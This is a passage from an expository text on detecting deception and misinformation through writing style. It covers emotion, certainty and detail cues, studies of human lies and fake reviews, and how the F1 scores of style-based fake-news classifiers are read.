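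A fine-tuned language model learns its own features, so nobody has to supply a list of boosters. The model has already learned to predict words by training on a huge amount of text, and it represents each word as a set of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. "Certain" therefore gets different numbers after "not" than after "absolutely". To fine-tune the model, the builder adds a final step that turns these numbers into a score, runs labelled examples through it, and repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the errors. If boosters help to predict the labels, these adjustments make the model respond to them, along with anything else that helps, including topics and names.

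In Pei and Jurgens's study, a fine-tuned model's predictions of certainty correlated with human ratings at 0.57 on a random sample of findings. A simpler model that used the frequency of every word reached 0.44, and one that used only the frequencies of individual hedges did no better than chance.

### Scoring two passages

The two invented passages below describe the same event in 40 words each. The first is sensational:

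> Panic hit Eastmere after an alarming leak! Families fear the water and hate the arrogant council. This disaster was clearly avoidable, and officials are obviously dishonest. They betrayed us. The crisis will definitely get worse, and nobody here is safe.

The second is sober:

> On Tuesday a pipe leaked at the Mill Lane waterworks in Eastmere. Engineers replaced the pipe and tested twelve samples. Two contained 40 micrograms of lead per litre. The council said the cause was unclear and might involve old valves.

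The example measures emotion with the eight words from Sikosana and colleagues. The sensational passage contains five of them: "panic", "alarming", "fear", "disaster" and "crisis". The boosters and hedges come from the lists in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. The sensational passage has three boosters ("clearly", "obviously" and "definitely"), and the sober one has two hedges ("unclear" and "might").

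For the category model, leaving out linking verbs such as "is", the sensational passage has one descriptive verb ("hit"), one interpretive verb ("betrayed"), two state verbs ("fear" and "hate") and six adjectives. The sober passage has four descriptive verbs ("leaked", "replaced", "tested" and "said"), two state verbs ("contained" and "involve") and two adjectives. Their scores are

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 2 \times 3 + 6 \times 4}{10} = 3.30 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 + 2 \times 4}{8} = 2.25$$

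The concreteness scores use made-up ratings for the common nouns only. Nouns for things a person can see or touch, such as "water" and "valves", get a 5, and the rest, such as "panic" and "cause", get a 2.

| Measure | Sensational | Sober |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion words per 100 words | 5 ÷ 40 × 100 = 12.5 | 0 |
| Boosters per 100 words | 3 ÷ 40 × 100 = 7.5 | 0 |
| Hedges per 100 words | 0 | 2 ÷ 40 × 100 = 5.0 |
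| Net uncertainty per 1,000 words | −3 ÷ 40 × 1,000 = −75 | 2 ÷ 40 × 1,000 = 50 |
| Abstractness, without nouns | 33 ÷ 10 = 3.30 | 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25 |
| Abstractness, with nouns | 78 ÷ 19 = 4.11 | 93 ÷ 23 = 4.04 |
| Concreteness of common nouns | 28 ÷ 8 = 3.50 | 43 ÷ 11 = 3.91 |
| Named places, times and quantities per 100 words | 1 ÷ 40 × 100 = 2.5 | 6 ÷ 40 × 100 = 15.0 |
| Personal pronouns per 100 words | 2 ÷ 40 × 100 = 5.0 | 0 |
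| Readability (LIX; higher is harder) | 40 ÷ 5 + 32.5 = 40.5 | 40 ÷ 4 + 27.5 = 37.5 |

The passages differ clearly in emotion, certainty and specific detail, as expected, because they are caricatures. The gap in abstractness depends on whether nouns are counted. It is more than a point without them but almost disappears with them, because the sober passage has 15 nouns and each scores 5, even though most are names or physical things. The passages' readability scores are close, with the sensational one rated slightly harder because of long words such as "avoidable".

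Smaller choices also affect the scores. The certainty list in *Who Saw It Coming?* contains "obvious" but not "obviously", so with exact matching the sensational passage gets a net uncertainty of −50 instead of −75. The category model also treats "hit" as a concrete action, although it is used figuratively to describe panic. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* similarly criticizes methods that count verbs and adjectives without considering the wider context.

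### Where counting fails

A word list that includes "certain" counts it as a booster in "It is not certain that the water is safe", even though the sentence expresses doubt. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* handles negation by ignoring a match if any of the three words before it is "not", "no", "never" or a similar word. In "not clearly safe", this rule removes the false booster but does not record the doubt. In "The council did not say the water was definitely safe", "definitely" still counts as a booster because "not" is more than three words before it.

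Other constructions reverse a word's effect without negation. *Text Analysis using custom dictionaries*, a guide to running LIWC from the programming language Python, analyses an optimistic line from Barack Obama's first inaugural address, which says that "we have chosen hope over fear". LIWC gives the line an emotional tone of 25.77, on a percentile scale where higher means more positive. The line mentions fear, conflict and discord, but only as things Obama rejects.

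Quoted speech causes a similar error in news. If the sober passage also reported that one resident called the leak "a disaster", its emotional load would rise from 0 to 2.1 per 100 words, although the reporter's own wording would be just as calm. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* leaves quotations in because they are rare in the texts it studies, but they may not be rare in news. However, removing quotations can cause a detector to miss sensationalism, because a writer can make an article sensational by choosing only the angriest quotes.

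A word list can rarely detect irony. It would count "Another triumph for Eastmere's council!", written after a third leak, as praise. Hunter and Grant did not count implied meanings like this as misses, because LIWC is not designed to detect them. LIWC therefore finds an even smaller share of all expressed emotion than their recall figures suggest.

Many words also change tone depending on the subject. "Emergency crews lifted the flood warning" is good news, but two of its six words are on the list of eight. A list that counts any word beginning with "appear" as a hedge would count "appeared" in "The mayor appeared in court". Normal levels of certainty also differ between subjects. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found hedges in nearly all articles in most fields, but less consistently in journals on fractals and electronics, perhaps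 because mathematical results need no hedging. A detector with one threshold for every subject would treat these differences between subjects as differences in style.

LIWC's developers argue that errors like these matter less as the amount of text grows. Someone who writes "mad about each other" will probably also use positive words, which outweigh the false match for anger. Hunter and Grant reply that the errors they found were frequent and consistent across authors. More text cancels out random errors but not systematic ones, such as those that occur when an article on flooding uses "warning" in every paragraph.

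Very short texts have the opposite problem. The statements in the LIAR dataset average 18 words, so a single emotion word moves the score from 0 to 5.6 per 100. Suppose that a writer uses two emotion words per 100 on average, and that each word is an independent draw. The chance that an 18-word statement contains none is

$$0.98^{18} \approx 0.70$$

so about 70 per cent of this writer's statements would look completely unemotional. Sikosana and colleagues left out posts of fewer than three words, but that removes only the most extreme cases.

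Some researchers record only whether a feature is present, as Zhao and Fu did for sentiment words and extreme adverbs. This avoids extreme rates in short texts, but longer texts are more likely to contain the feature. On the same assumptions, an emotion word would appear in 30 per cent of 18-word texts and 87 per cent of 100-word texts by the same writer.

Scoring a long text requires a way to combine the scores of its sentences. Shao and Sourati found that averaging certainty over a paper's concluding sentences hid the few uncertain ones among many neutral ones, so they used the lowest score instead. Someone building a misinformation detector might prefer the highest score, to catch a single wild claim in an otherwise careful article. But the more sentences an article has, the more likely one of them is to get an extreme score by mistake.

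## Whether the cues hold from one kind of text to another

A detector trained on one kind of text can work on another only if the cues it learned also distinguish false from true text there. If lying itself changed how people write, features that identify a false alibi might also identify a false news story. Gröndahl and Asokan call such a feature a content-invariant stylistic trace of deception, because it would appear whatever the text was about. Their 2019 review compares studies of e-mails, opinions, hotel reviews, scientific papers and other texts to see whether the same features recur.

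### Four hypotheses

The review starts from features that at least three studies had linked to deception. Nine studies found more emotional language in deceptive text, seven found vaguer or more abstract language, and three found more words of certainty. The studies disagreed about "I" and other first-person pronouns: five found more of them and four found fewer. The review turns this list into four hypotheses:

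- Deceptive text is emotional.
- Deceptive text sounds certain.
- Deceptive text lacks detail.
- Deceptive text avoids the first person.

The wish to persuade could produce the patterns in the first two hypotheses, and a lack of first-hand knowledge could produce those in the last two. Gröndahl and Asokan followed this reasoning when they predicted fewer first-person pronouns in the last hypothesis, even though slightly more studies had found the opposite.

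### Lies told on request

The simplest way to know which statements are lies is to ask people to lie. *Lying Words* (Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2003) combined five such experiments with 287 students. In three of them, students argued both for their real opinion on abortion and for the opposite one, on video, at a keyboard or by hand. In another, they described friends and people they disliked, both honestly and as if their feelings were reversed. In the last, half of the students took a dollar from a book, and all of them denied taking it when questioned by an interrogator.

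The researchers counted words with LIWC and left out categories that reflect subject matter, such as death and religion. They fitted a classifier to four of the experiments and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each experiment. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the accuracy and, for three kinds of word, the difference in use between truths and lies, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means truth-tellers used the words more.

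| Test experiment | Statements | Accuracy | "I", "me", "my" | Negative emotion words | "But", "except", "without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, on video | 202 | 59% | 0.31 | −0.19 | 0.40 |
| Abortion, typed | 88 | 59% | 0.85 | −0.27 | 1.23 |
| Abortion, by hand | 110 | 67% | 0.75 | −0.42 | 0.91 |
| Liked and disliked people | 108 | 53% | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Mock crime | 60 | 48% | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.30 |

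The classifier beat chance only on abortion, where two of its four training experiments covered the same topic. The cues in the table changed with the topic, which may explain why it failed on the other two experiments. Students lying about abortion used "I" less than truth-tellers, but students lying about the dollar used it more. Liars used more negative emotion words in four experiments but fewer when they talked about people they liked and disliked.

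Newman and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 61 per cent. This probably overstates how well the profile would work on new lies, because they fitted their equation to the same 568 statements that it then classified. The equation still did better than people on the abortion statements, classifying 67 per cent correctly, against 52 per cent for human judges, who believed most of what they read.

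The researchers argue that the markers are fairly consistent, because the five equations agreed closely. But any two shared three of their four training experiments, so they would have agreed to some extent anyway. Public accounts of the work included fewer caveats. In UT Austin's *Word Choice Detects Everything from Love to Lies to Leadership* (2011), Pennebaker says that people who tell the truth "use 'I' more", but does not mention the mock crime.

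Studies of other lies told on request gave equally mixed results. *On lying and being lied to* (Hancock and colleagues, 2008) analysed 242 transcripts of typed conversations. Liars referred to themselves less, which fits a lack of first-hand experience, but contrary to that explanation they used more words for seeing and touching. In a question-and-answer game with 60 people, Lee and colleagues found that liars used more words expressing certainty but also more first-person pronouns. In two versions of a group exercise about surviving in a desert, Zhou and colleagues found that deceivers gave more information about places, times and perceptions, although under the theory they should give less.

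### Lies with something at stake

Students who lie for an experimenter lose nothing if they fail, so they may choose their words less carefully than real deceivers do. But researchers have more trouble finding out which texts are deceptive when the texts come from outside an experiment.

Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Louwerse and colleagues, whose study Gröndahl and Asokan describe, scored the company's e-mails for abstractness with a version of the linguistic category model. They expected deceivers to prefer abstract statements because those are harder to verify. They grouped the e-mails by sending time into sixteen events, some closely linked to deception within the company, and found that the language was more abstract around those events. But the labels apply to periods, much as a publisher-level label applies to an outlet, so the result doesn't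 show that the abstract e-mails were the deceptive ones.

First-person pronouns tended to be more common around the deceptive events, the reverse of what Newman and Hancock had found among students. Another team, Keila and Skillicorn, ranked Enron e-mails by Newman's cues. Deceptive messages ranked near the top, but so did other unusual messages, including some that were merely inappropriate. The accuracy of the ranking is unknown because there are no reliable labels showing which e-mails were deceptive.

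Larcker and Zakolyukina compared fraudulent and truthful statements by company executives discussing financial results in conference calls. Deception went with words of certainty among chief financial officers but with words of hesitation among chief executives. A detector that had learned its cue from finance chiefs would therefore tend to classify deceptive chief executives as truthful, although both groups discuss company accounts in the same setting. The review suggests that the features may partly reflect the executives' personal styles. However, deceptive speakers in both jobs made more general references to groups and used fewer mildly positive words.

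Hancock and Markowitz avoided some of these complications by comparing fraudulent and truthful papers in one genre by one author, Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist who fabricated data for many publications. The fraudulent papers contained more emotional words, words of certainty, amplifiers such as "vastly" and terms for scientific methods. They contained fewer adjectives and fewer words such as "somewhat" and "slightly". A program using these differences classified 71 per cent of the papers correctly.

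This is some of the best evidence that style can reveal falsehood in formal prose. But the task was much easier than screening news, because the program compared Stapel's fraudulent papers with his own genuine ones. It still misclassified 29% of the papers, and Hancock and Markowitz caution against using the method in wider fraud investigations, partly because scientific writing has its own conventions.

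### Fake hotel reviews

Among the review's studies of deceptive text written by people, those on fake hotel reviews report the highest accuracies. Ott and colleagues used 400 truthful positive reviews and 400 fake positive reviews written by crowdworkers. A classifier that combined LIWC categories with the frequencies of word pairs reached 89.8 per cent accuracy. Feng and colleagues raised this to 91.2 per cent by adding features of sentence structure.

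Part of that success comes from content, because word pairs capture what a review mentions, and the fake reviews said more about things outside the hotel. The fakes were also less concrete, as the hypothesis about detail predicts. But frequent use of "I" was one of the strongest signs of a fake, which contradicts the fourth hypothesis. Using "I" helps someone who has never seen the hotel convince readers that they stayed there.

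Fake positive reviews had more positive and fewer negative emotion words than truthful ones. When Ott and colleagues repeated the work with negative reviews, the fakes had more negative emotion words than the truthful reviews. Newman and colleagues had suggested that guilt or stress about lying produced the negative emotion words in their students' lies. If that were the cause here, fake positive reviews should also have had more negative words. Ott and colleagues conclude that the writers were exaggerating whatever message they had to deliver.

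How much detail a fake review contains depends on who writes it. Li and colleagues compared fake reviews by crowdworkers with fake reviews by experts, and found that the experts' reviews were highly informative and descriptive. A detector trained on the crowdworkers' reviews would have learned to look for vagueness and would tend to pass the experts' reviews. A similar problem arises with products that a faker can research, such as cameras, because the faker can copy the specifications into a review without owning the product.

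### Why the cues reverse

The table sorts the findings by hypothesis. It follows the review's classification, except that it adds the executives to the row on certainty, where the review's tally leaves them out. In the theft game, an experiment by Burgoon and colleagues, deceivers wrote longer, more emotional and less specific messages.

| Hypothesis | Supported by | Contradicted by |
|---|---|---|
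| Deceptive text is emotional | Theft game; desert exercise; students' opinions and mock crime; Stapel's papers; fake hotel reviews | Dating profiles |
| Deceptive text sounds certain | Question-and-answer game; opinions on abortion, the death penalty and a best friend; Stapel's papers; chief financial officers | Chief executives |
| Deceptive text lacks detail | Theft game; Enron e-mails; fake reviews by crowdworkers | Desert exercise, in a later study; fake reviews by experts |
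| Deceptive text avoids the first person | Students' opinions; typed conversations; dating profiles | Question-and-answer game; Enron e-mails; fake hotel reviews |

Emotion is the cue with the most consistent support, but the kind of emotion changes with the text, depending on what the writer wants readers to believe. Toma and Hancock checked online dating profiles against the facts about their owners and found fewer negative emotion words in the deceptive ones, as you would expect from people trying to look attractive.

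Gröndahl and Asokan explain the reversals by the same two tendencies that led to the hypotheses, persuasion and ignorance, which can have opposite effects on wording. A deceiver who wants to seem experienced will write "I" and may invent details, while one who fears getting the details wrong will stay general and impersonal. Which effect is stronger depends on the task. A fake reviewer has to pose as a guest, but a suspect may prefer not to appear in the story.

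Some contradictions may instead come from how researchers measure detail. In the linguistic category model, adjectives are the most abstract kind of word, so a text with many adjectives counts as vague. But the review treats the shortage of adjectives in Stapel's fraudulent papers as a lack of descriptive detail. A high count of adjectives in one study and a low count in another thus support the same hypothesis. Until researchers agree on a measure of detail, it will be hard to say how often the hypothesis fails.

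A cue can also reflect the topic. In a study of bullying on Twitter, words of fear were common in posts by bullies, victims, accusers and bystanders. Such words might help a program find posts about bullying, but not identify which of them bullies wrote.

Persuasive writing is also difficult for misinformation detectors, because honest people exaggerate, appeal to feeling and sound sure of themselves when they want to convince someone. An honest campaigner for cleaner water might use the same cues as a dishonest one.

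### Average effects across 44 studies

Small studies give scattered results even when the real effect is constant, so counting studies for and against a hypothesis can exaggerate their disagreement. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by averaging the effects and giving larger studies more weight. *Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) did this for 79 cues that computer programs had counted in 44 studies. These figures come from a fuller version in Hauch's 2015 doctoral dissertation on verbal signs of lying, and the effects are in standard deviations.

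| Cue | Effect | More common in |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of content words | 0.48 | Truthful accounts |
| Anger words | 0.27 | Lies |
| "But", "except", "without" and similar words | 0.24 | Truthful accounts |
| All first-person pronouns | 0.14 | Truthful accounts |
| "I", "me" and "my" only | No reliable difference | – |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | 0.13 | Truthful accounts |
| Emotion words of unspecified kind | 0.11 | Lies |
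| Words of certainty | No reliable difference | – |
| Sensory and perceptual words | 0.06 | Truthful accounts |
| Words for time and place | No reliable difference | – |

On average, the results weakly support the four hypotheses. Lies are slightly more emotional and contain slightly fewer hedges, though not more words of certainty, and there is almost no evidence that they differ from truthful accounts in detail. The effect of 0.27 for anger words means that a random lie contains more of them than a random truthful account about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance, if both follow bell curves of equal width.

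Truth-tellers used words such as "but" and "without" at least as much as liars in all five of Newman's experiments, and more in the meta-analysis. Zhao and Fu, summarising earlier research, also list these words as rarer in health rumours. This is more consistent than Gröndahl and Asokan expected in their review, where they thought the words unlikely to mark deception across different texts, though Hancock's typed conversations did not confirm the pattern. Newman and colleagues suggest that liars avoid such words because keeping track of what did *not* happen takes mental effort. The words are a reasonable place to look for a general sign of deception, if one exists, but the average effect is too small to identify individual lies.

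Most of the effects also changed with the situation, so chance alone doesn't explain the disagreements in the review. For "I", "me" and "my", the average is near zero because opposite effects cancel out. Liars used these words less than truth-tellers when describing negative events (by 0.27) but more when describing neutral ones (by 0.25). They also used them less in face-to-face exchanges and more when they wrote or spoke without interaction. A news article most resembles the last case, where avoiding "I" is not a cue to lying.

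An older meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues found practically no average effect for self-references (0.01), with 12 estimates ranging from −0.91 to +0.86. Newman and colleagues replied that the underlying studies had measured different things. Some counted words like "me", while others counted sentences with the speaker as the subject. This is a fair objection, but the newer meta-analysis includes only computer counts and still finds the reversal between negative and neutral events.

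Editing may also weaken some of the cues. Liars' accounts were shorter than truthful ones by 0.33 standard deviations when people wrote by hand, but by only 0.10 when they typed. Hauch suggests that typing gives liars a chance to revise, and cites an experiment in which people used the backspace and delete keys more when they lied. A published article usually goes through much more revision than an answer typed in a laboratory.

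Gaps in the evidence could shift these averages in either direction. The meta-analysis excluded more than 50 studies, mostly because they did not report enough statistics or had counted words in an incompatible way. Very few of the remaining studies had highly motivated liars. In those few, the difference in negative emotion words was larger than average, so laboratory lies may understate that cue. Only four studies used a language other than English, and culture can affect even pronoun use. In one study, North African participants used "I" most when they lied, while White British participants used it most when they told the truth. Hauch is "rather skeptical at this time" about whether computer programs can detect lies.

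### Misinformation compared with other texts

Studies of misinformation itself report clearer differences, especially in emotion. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a systematic review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional arguments and rhetoric in health misinformation than in factual information.

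In 2022, Carrasco-Farré published one of the largest comparisons, covering more than 92,000 articles. Carrasco-Farré examined how reliable news differed from clickbait, conspiracy theories, fake news, hate speech, junk science and rumours in sentiment, appeals to moral values and social identity, grammatical complexity and variety of vocabulary. The misinformation differed significantly from reliable news, and Carrasco-Farré calls the differences "the fingerprints of misinformation".

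The collection is large enough that these differences are unlikely to be accidents of sampling, but their cause is less clear. They need not come from deception, since a conspiracy theorist may sincerely believe what they write, and hate speech or clickbait can be free of false claims. The differences could still help a moderator find these genres.

In smaller studies, the differences within one collection can be large. Zhao and Fu coded 1,500 health items from two Chinese fact-checking sites, 300 true and 1,200 rumours. Sentiment words appeared in 76 per cent of the rumours and 29 per cent of the true items. Repeated punctuation, such as a string of exclamation marks, appeared in 22 per cent of the rumours and 12 per cent of the true items. First-person pronouns appeared in only 5 per cent of the rumours but 59 per cent of the true items, a far bigger gap than in the experiments on lying.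 The count includes "we" and "our", which a health authority might use in an announcement, so the gap may partly reflect who was speaking.

In a 2025 study, Sikosana and colleagues found a different combination when they compared 7,588 false narratives about Covid-19 with 10,700 posts from general discussion of Covid-19 and 5,787 posts about monkeypox. The false narratives used eight words chosen by the researchers, including "panic" and "crisis", about 2.5 times as often as either of the other collections. Yet they had the fewest exclamation marks, with 0.009 per post, compared with 0.056 in the general Covid-19 posts and 0.120 in the monkeypox posts. The researchers call this "covert emotionality" and suggest that a restrained tone makes the false claims seem more credible.

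The false narratives were also the hardest to read, averaging about the level of a third-year college student on a readability formula, compared with about eleventh grade for the general Covid-19 posts. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes the reverse, with misinformation easier to read than factual news. A detector that treated simple prose as suspicious would therefore do badly on the pandemic narratives, and the opposite rule would do badly on the simpler misinformation.

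However, Sikosana and colleagues did not compare matched true and false posts, and neither of their comparison collections consists only of verified facts. They acknowledge that how each collection was compiled may explain some of the differences. For example, the false narratives came from fact-checking organisations. If some are the fact-checkers' summaries and not the original posts, that could explain the lack of exclamation marks.

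The emotional cue is also rare. If the published averages are counts per post, the false narratives averaged 0.077 uses of the eight words per post, so at least 92% of those posts had none. The 2.5-fold difference is an interesting finding about the collection, but the list would miss nearly all of its false posts.

### How far the review's conclusion reaches

Gröndahl and Asokan conclude that there is no evidence of a trace of deception that stays the same across different content. Such a trace could still exist, because their hypotheses cover only features that several researchers had already measured. They would have missed a trace in some other property of wording.

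Some of the failures are also less decisive than they look, because the tests used few statements. Newman's classifier scored 48 per cent on 60 statements about the mock crime and 53 per cent on 108 statements about liked and disliked people. Treating each statement as independent gives 95 per cent confidence intervals with upper limits of about 61 and 62 per cent. The experiments therefore can't rule out a weak signal that carries over between topics, but they make it unlikely that there is one as strong as a general-use detector would need.

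According to the review, cues can help within one domain, preferably together with information about how users behave. But it is hard to decide how wide a domain is, because cues can vary even within one kind of text. Among fake hotel reviews, positive and negative ones differ in emotion, and those by amateurs and experts differ in detail. In conference calls, the cues differ between finance chiefs and chief executives. News covers more subjects and purposes than either, so a developer can't assume that cues from election stories will carry over to health stories without testing them.

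Leitner, Gula and colleagues (2021) read the review more cautiously. In *Understanding the dynamics emerging from infodemics*, they take it to show that a search for general cues might miss a significant share of such language, which leaves open the possibility that the cues catch the rest. They describe an alternative in which a program would identify a claim, the information offered for it and the rule that is supposed to connect the two, then look for gaps in the argument.

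Gröndahl and Asokan recommend comparing the content of different texts. Spammers often repeat a message in several places, and systems that look for similar reviews have reached F1 scores between 50 and 80 per cent. Another system got better at detecting trolls when it compared comments with the news articles they responded to, on the theory that trolls cite articles misleadingly. Such comparisons can expose a mismatch between texts, but they still don't reveal what the writer intended.

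## Training a classifier and reading its results

Cues that are weak individually may still be useful together, since a classifier can combine hundreds of them. Potthast and colleagues tried this on the BuzzFeed-Webis corpus, using one set of style features to separate partisan from mainstream news, satire from real news, and fake from real news. The three scores differ widely, and each is easy to misread without knowing which categories the classifier had to separate.

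### Features kept and discarded

Most of the features are sequences of one to three characters, stop words or parts of speech. Stop words are very common words such as "the" and "to". The stop words in "The council has lied to the town" are "the, has, to, the", which contain the three-word sequences "the has to" and "has to the". Other features include ten readability scores, such as LIX, and word counts based on the General Inquirer, a set of dictionaries from 1966. The features specific to news are the share of quoted words, the share of external links, and the number and average length of paragraphs.

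Potthast and colleagues then discarded every sequence that occurred in less than 10 per cent of the articles and every word that occurred in less than 2.5 per cent. They explain in the 2017 version of the study that most of the rare sequences were unique to one publisher. A slogan at the foot of every article, for example, would identify the outlet but not show how partisans write in general.

This filter removes rare topic words but not common ones. "Trump" probably appears in far more than one in ten articles from the 2016 US election campaign. If so, the letter sequence "ump" stayed in the model as a feature of style.

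### The forest and the folds

The classifier is a *random forest*, a large number of decision trees that vote on an article's class. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the article's measurements. In an invented example, the first question is whether the article has fewer than 15 paragraphs. If it does, the next is whether more than 5 per cent of its words are in quotation marks, and the questions continue until the tree reaches a class. Training chooses the questions and cut-offs that best separate the labelled articles.

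A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. A forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the articles and limits each question to a random selection of features. The trees then make different mistakes, and their majority vote is usually more reliable than any one of them. To stop the forest from favouring the larger class, Potthast and colleagues repeated articles from the smaller class until both classes had the same number of articles in the training data.

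They divided the nine publishers into three groups, or *folds*, each with one left-wing, one right-wing and one mainstream publisher. They trained a forest on two folds and tested it on the third, repeating this until each fold had been used once for testing. Every article was therefore classified by a forest trained on no articles from the same publisher. If they had split the articles at random instead, the forest could have scored better by recognising publishers, even when the task was to detect fake news, because some publishers had far more of it than others.

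To represent topic, the researchers also trained a forest on a *bag of words*, which records how often each word occurs and ignores the order. If the bag of words does as well as the style features, there is little reason to credit style for the result. Finally, they calculated the score of a rule that gives every article the same label.

### Three scores

The F1 scores below are for the class named first.

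| Classes separated | Precision | Recall | F1, style | F1, bag of words | F1, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan from mainstream | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Satire from real news | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Fake from real, partisan articles only | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Using style features, the random forest found 89 per cent of the hyperpartisan articles but also flagged 38 per cent of the mainstream ones. This is a success because the model had not been trained on articles from these publishers. But each article took its label from its publisher, so even a restrained report from Occupy Democrats counts as hyperpartisan. *Computational Assessment of Hyperpartisanship in News Titles* (2023) avoids this problem by starting from 2,200 titles that people labelled individually by hand.

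The satire score comes from a different collection, 180 satirical and 180 real articles assembled by Victoria Rubin and colleagues. Their classifier had reached an F1 of 0.87 with features that included topic and absurdity. Much of the collection came from four outlets, which *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) lists as The Onion and The Beaverton for satire and The Toronto Star and The New York Times for real news. Potthast and colleagues trained on three-quarters of the articles and tested on the rest. They don't mention putting each outlet's articles in only one of the two sets, so the forest may have learned to recognise The Onion. The test also didn't measure whether the forest could tell satire from fake news, which a moderator would need to do to avoid removing satire.

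### What 0.46 hides

The score for fake news follows from its precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.43 \times 0.49}{0.43 + 0.49} \approx 0.46$$

A reader could take this for a detector that works about half the time. But 291 of the 749 partisan articles with factual content were fake, or 39 per cent, so a rule that called every article fake would have a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 1:

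$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.39 \times 1}{0.39 + 1} \approx 0.56$$

The rule that calls everything real wins on accuracy, with 61 per cent against the forest's 55.

F1 rewards high recall, and nobody would use a detector that flags everything, so scoring below the "all fake" rule doesn't by itself make the forest a bad detector. A fairer comparison is a rule that flags the same number of articles at random. On the published rates, the forest flagged about 332 of the 749 articles, and about 143 of those were fake. A random 332 would include about 129 fakes, some 14 fewer than the forest found.

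The score of 0.46 came from separate classifiers for left-wing and right-wing articles. A single classifier for both scored 0.41, and flipping a coin for each article would score about 0.44. Potthast and colleagues conclude that style-based fake news classification "simply does not work in general". Their evidence covers one week, one country and six publishers, which is a narrow basis for such a general claim, but it doesn't suggest that the method works.

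They left the mainstream articles out of this test because only 8 of them were fake. Including them would have made the result look better. Suppose someone ran the hyperpartisan detector on all 1,563 articles with factual content and labeled every article it flagged as fake. If it flagged true and false partisan articles at the same rate, the 976 articles it flagged would include about 262 of the 299 fakes, for an F1 of 0.41. Labeling every article fake would score only 0.32. The detector would therefore beat that simple rule even though it couldn't tell a false partisan article from a true one.

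### Why left and right look alike

The random forest did much worse at sorting articles into left, right and mainstream. It correctly classified only 20 per cent of the left-wing articles and labelled two-thirds of the rest as right-wing. Potthast and colleagues suspected that left-wing and right-wing partisans write in a similar style.

A random forest trained only on right-wing and mainstream articles classified 74 per cent of left-wing articles as right-wing. Another, trained only on left-wing and mainstream articles, classified 66 per cent of right-wing articles as left-wing. According to the 2017 version of the paper, the same forests put only 34 and 26 per cent of mainstream articles in the partisan class, so left-wing and right-wing articles resemble each other substantially. The resemblance isn't limited to style, because the gaps were about the same size with the bag of words, at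 68 per cent against 22 for the first forest and 48 against 13 for the second.

Their other check was *Unmasking*, a method for deciding whether two texts have the same author. High accuracy in separating two books doesn't show that they have different authors. *Measuring Differentiability* (Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow, 2007) illustrates this with Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables*. A classifier that used the 250 most frequent words could separate passages of the novel from Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter* with over 98 per cent accuracy. It did as well against books by Herman Melville and James Fenimore Cooper. To separate the two Hawthorne novels, though, the classifier depended on a handful of words, such as "he", which is more common in *The Scarlet Letter*, and "she", which is more common in *The House of the Seven Gables*.

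Unmasking uses this difference in depth:

1. Train a classifier to separate the two sets of passages, and measure its accuracy on passages it hasn't seen.
2. Remove the words that helped it most, for example the three strongest signs of each set.
3. Train and test again with the remaining words, and repeat.

As the most distinctive words are removed, the classifier's accuracy at telling the two books apart drops sharply if one author wrote both, because only a few words distinguished them, but declines slowly if they had different authors, because many small differences remain. On 21 nineteenth-century books by ten authors, Koppel and colleagues correctly identified 19 of 20 same-author pairings and 181 of 189 different-author pairings.

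Potthast and colleagues replaced the passages with articles, 100 from each political orientation, and averaged five runs. Accuracy fell distinctly faster for left against right than for either against the mainstream. Under the method's assumptions, this means that fewer features separate left from right than separate either from the mainstream. All three curves fell quickly, as expected when all the texts are news, and the researchers compared the slopes by eye, so the result shows only relative similarity.

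"A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News" describes what left-wing and right-wing partisan articles share as a common style of extremism. The similarity could also come from the kind of publisher. The partisan articles average around 400 words and the mainstream ones almost 700, and the mainstream publishers, ABC News, CNN and Politico, have large professional newsrooms. Partisan columns from an established newspaper would help to separate the two explanations, but the corpus has none.

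### Three more hopeful results

Other early experiments reported much better scores for detecting fake or unreliable news. Horne and Adalı's *This Just In* (2017) studied political news. *Truth of Varying Shades*, by Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, compared trusted news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues used one collection of short news items and one of celebrity stories.

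| Test | Texts in the unreliable class | Texts in the reliable class | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political news, article text | 75 from eight fake news sites | 75 from ten trusted outlets | 71% accuracy | 50% |
| Political news, titles | The same | The same | 78% accuracy | 50% |
| Four types of news, familiar sources | Satire, hoax and propaganda sites | Newspapers and news agencies | F1 of 0.91 | 0.26 |
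| Four types of news, new sources | The same types, other sites | Other agencies and newspapers | F1 of 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Short news items | 240 by crowdworkers | 240 by journalists | 78% accuracy | 50% |
| Celebrity stories | 100 judged false | 100 judged true | 73% accuracy | 50% |

Horne and Adalı took their fake articles from sites on a list of misleading outlets, each with at least one story that a fact-checker had found false. Their classifier for article text used four features: the number of nouns, the number of quotations, the length, and the ratio of different words to all words. A classifier can use these to tell a short post on a small website from a full-length report in The Guardian, whether or not the post is false. Potthast and colleagues object that Horne and Adalı's classifier may only have distinguished news sites. Horne and Adalı also chose the four features that differed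 most in the same articles they then used for testing, which tends to inflate accuracy.

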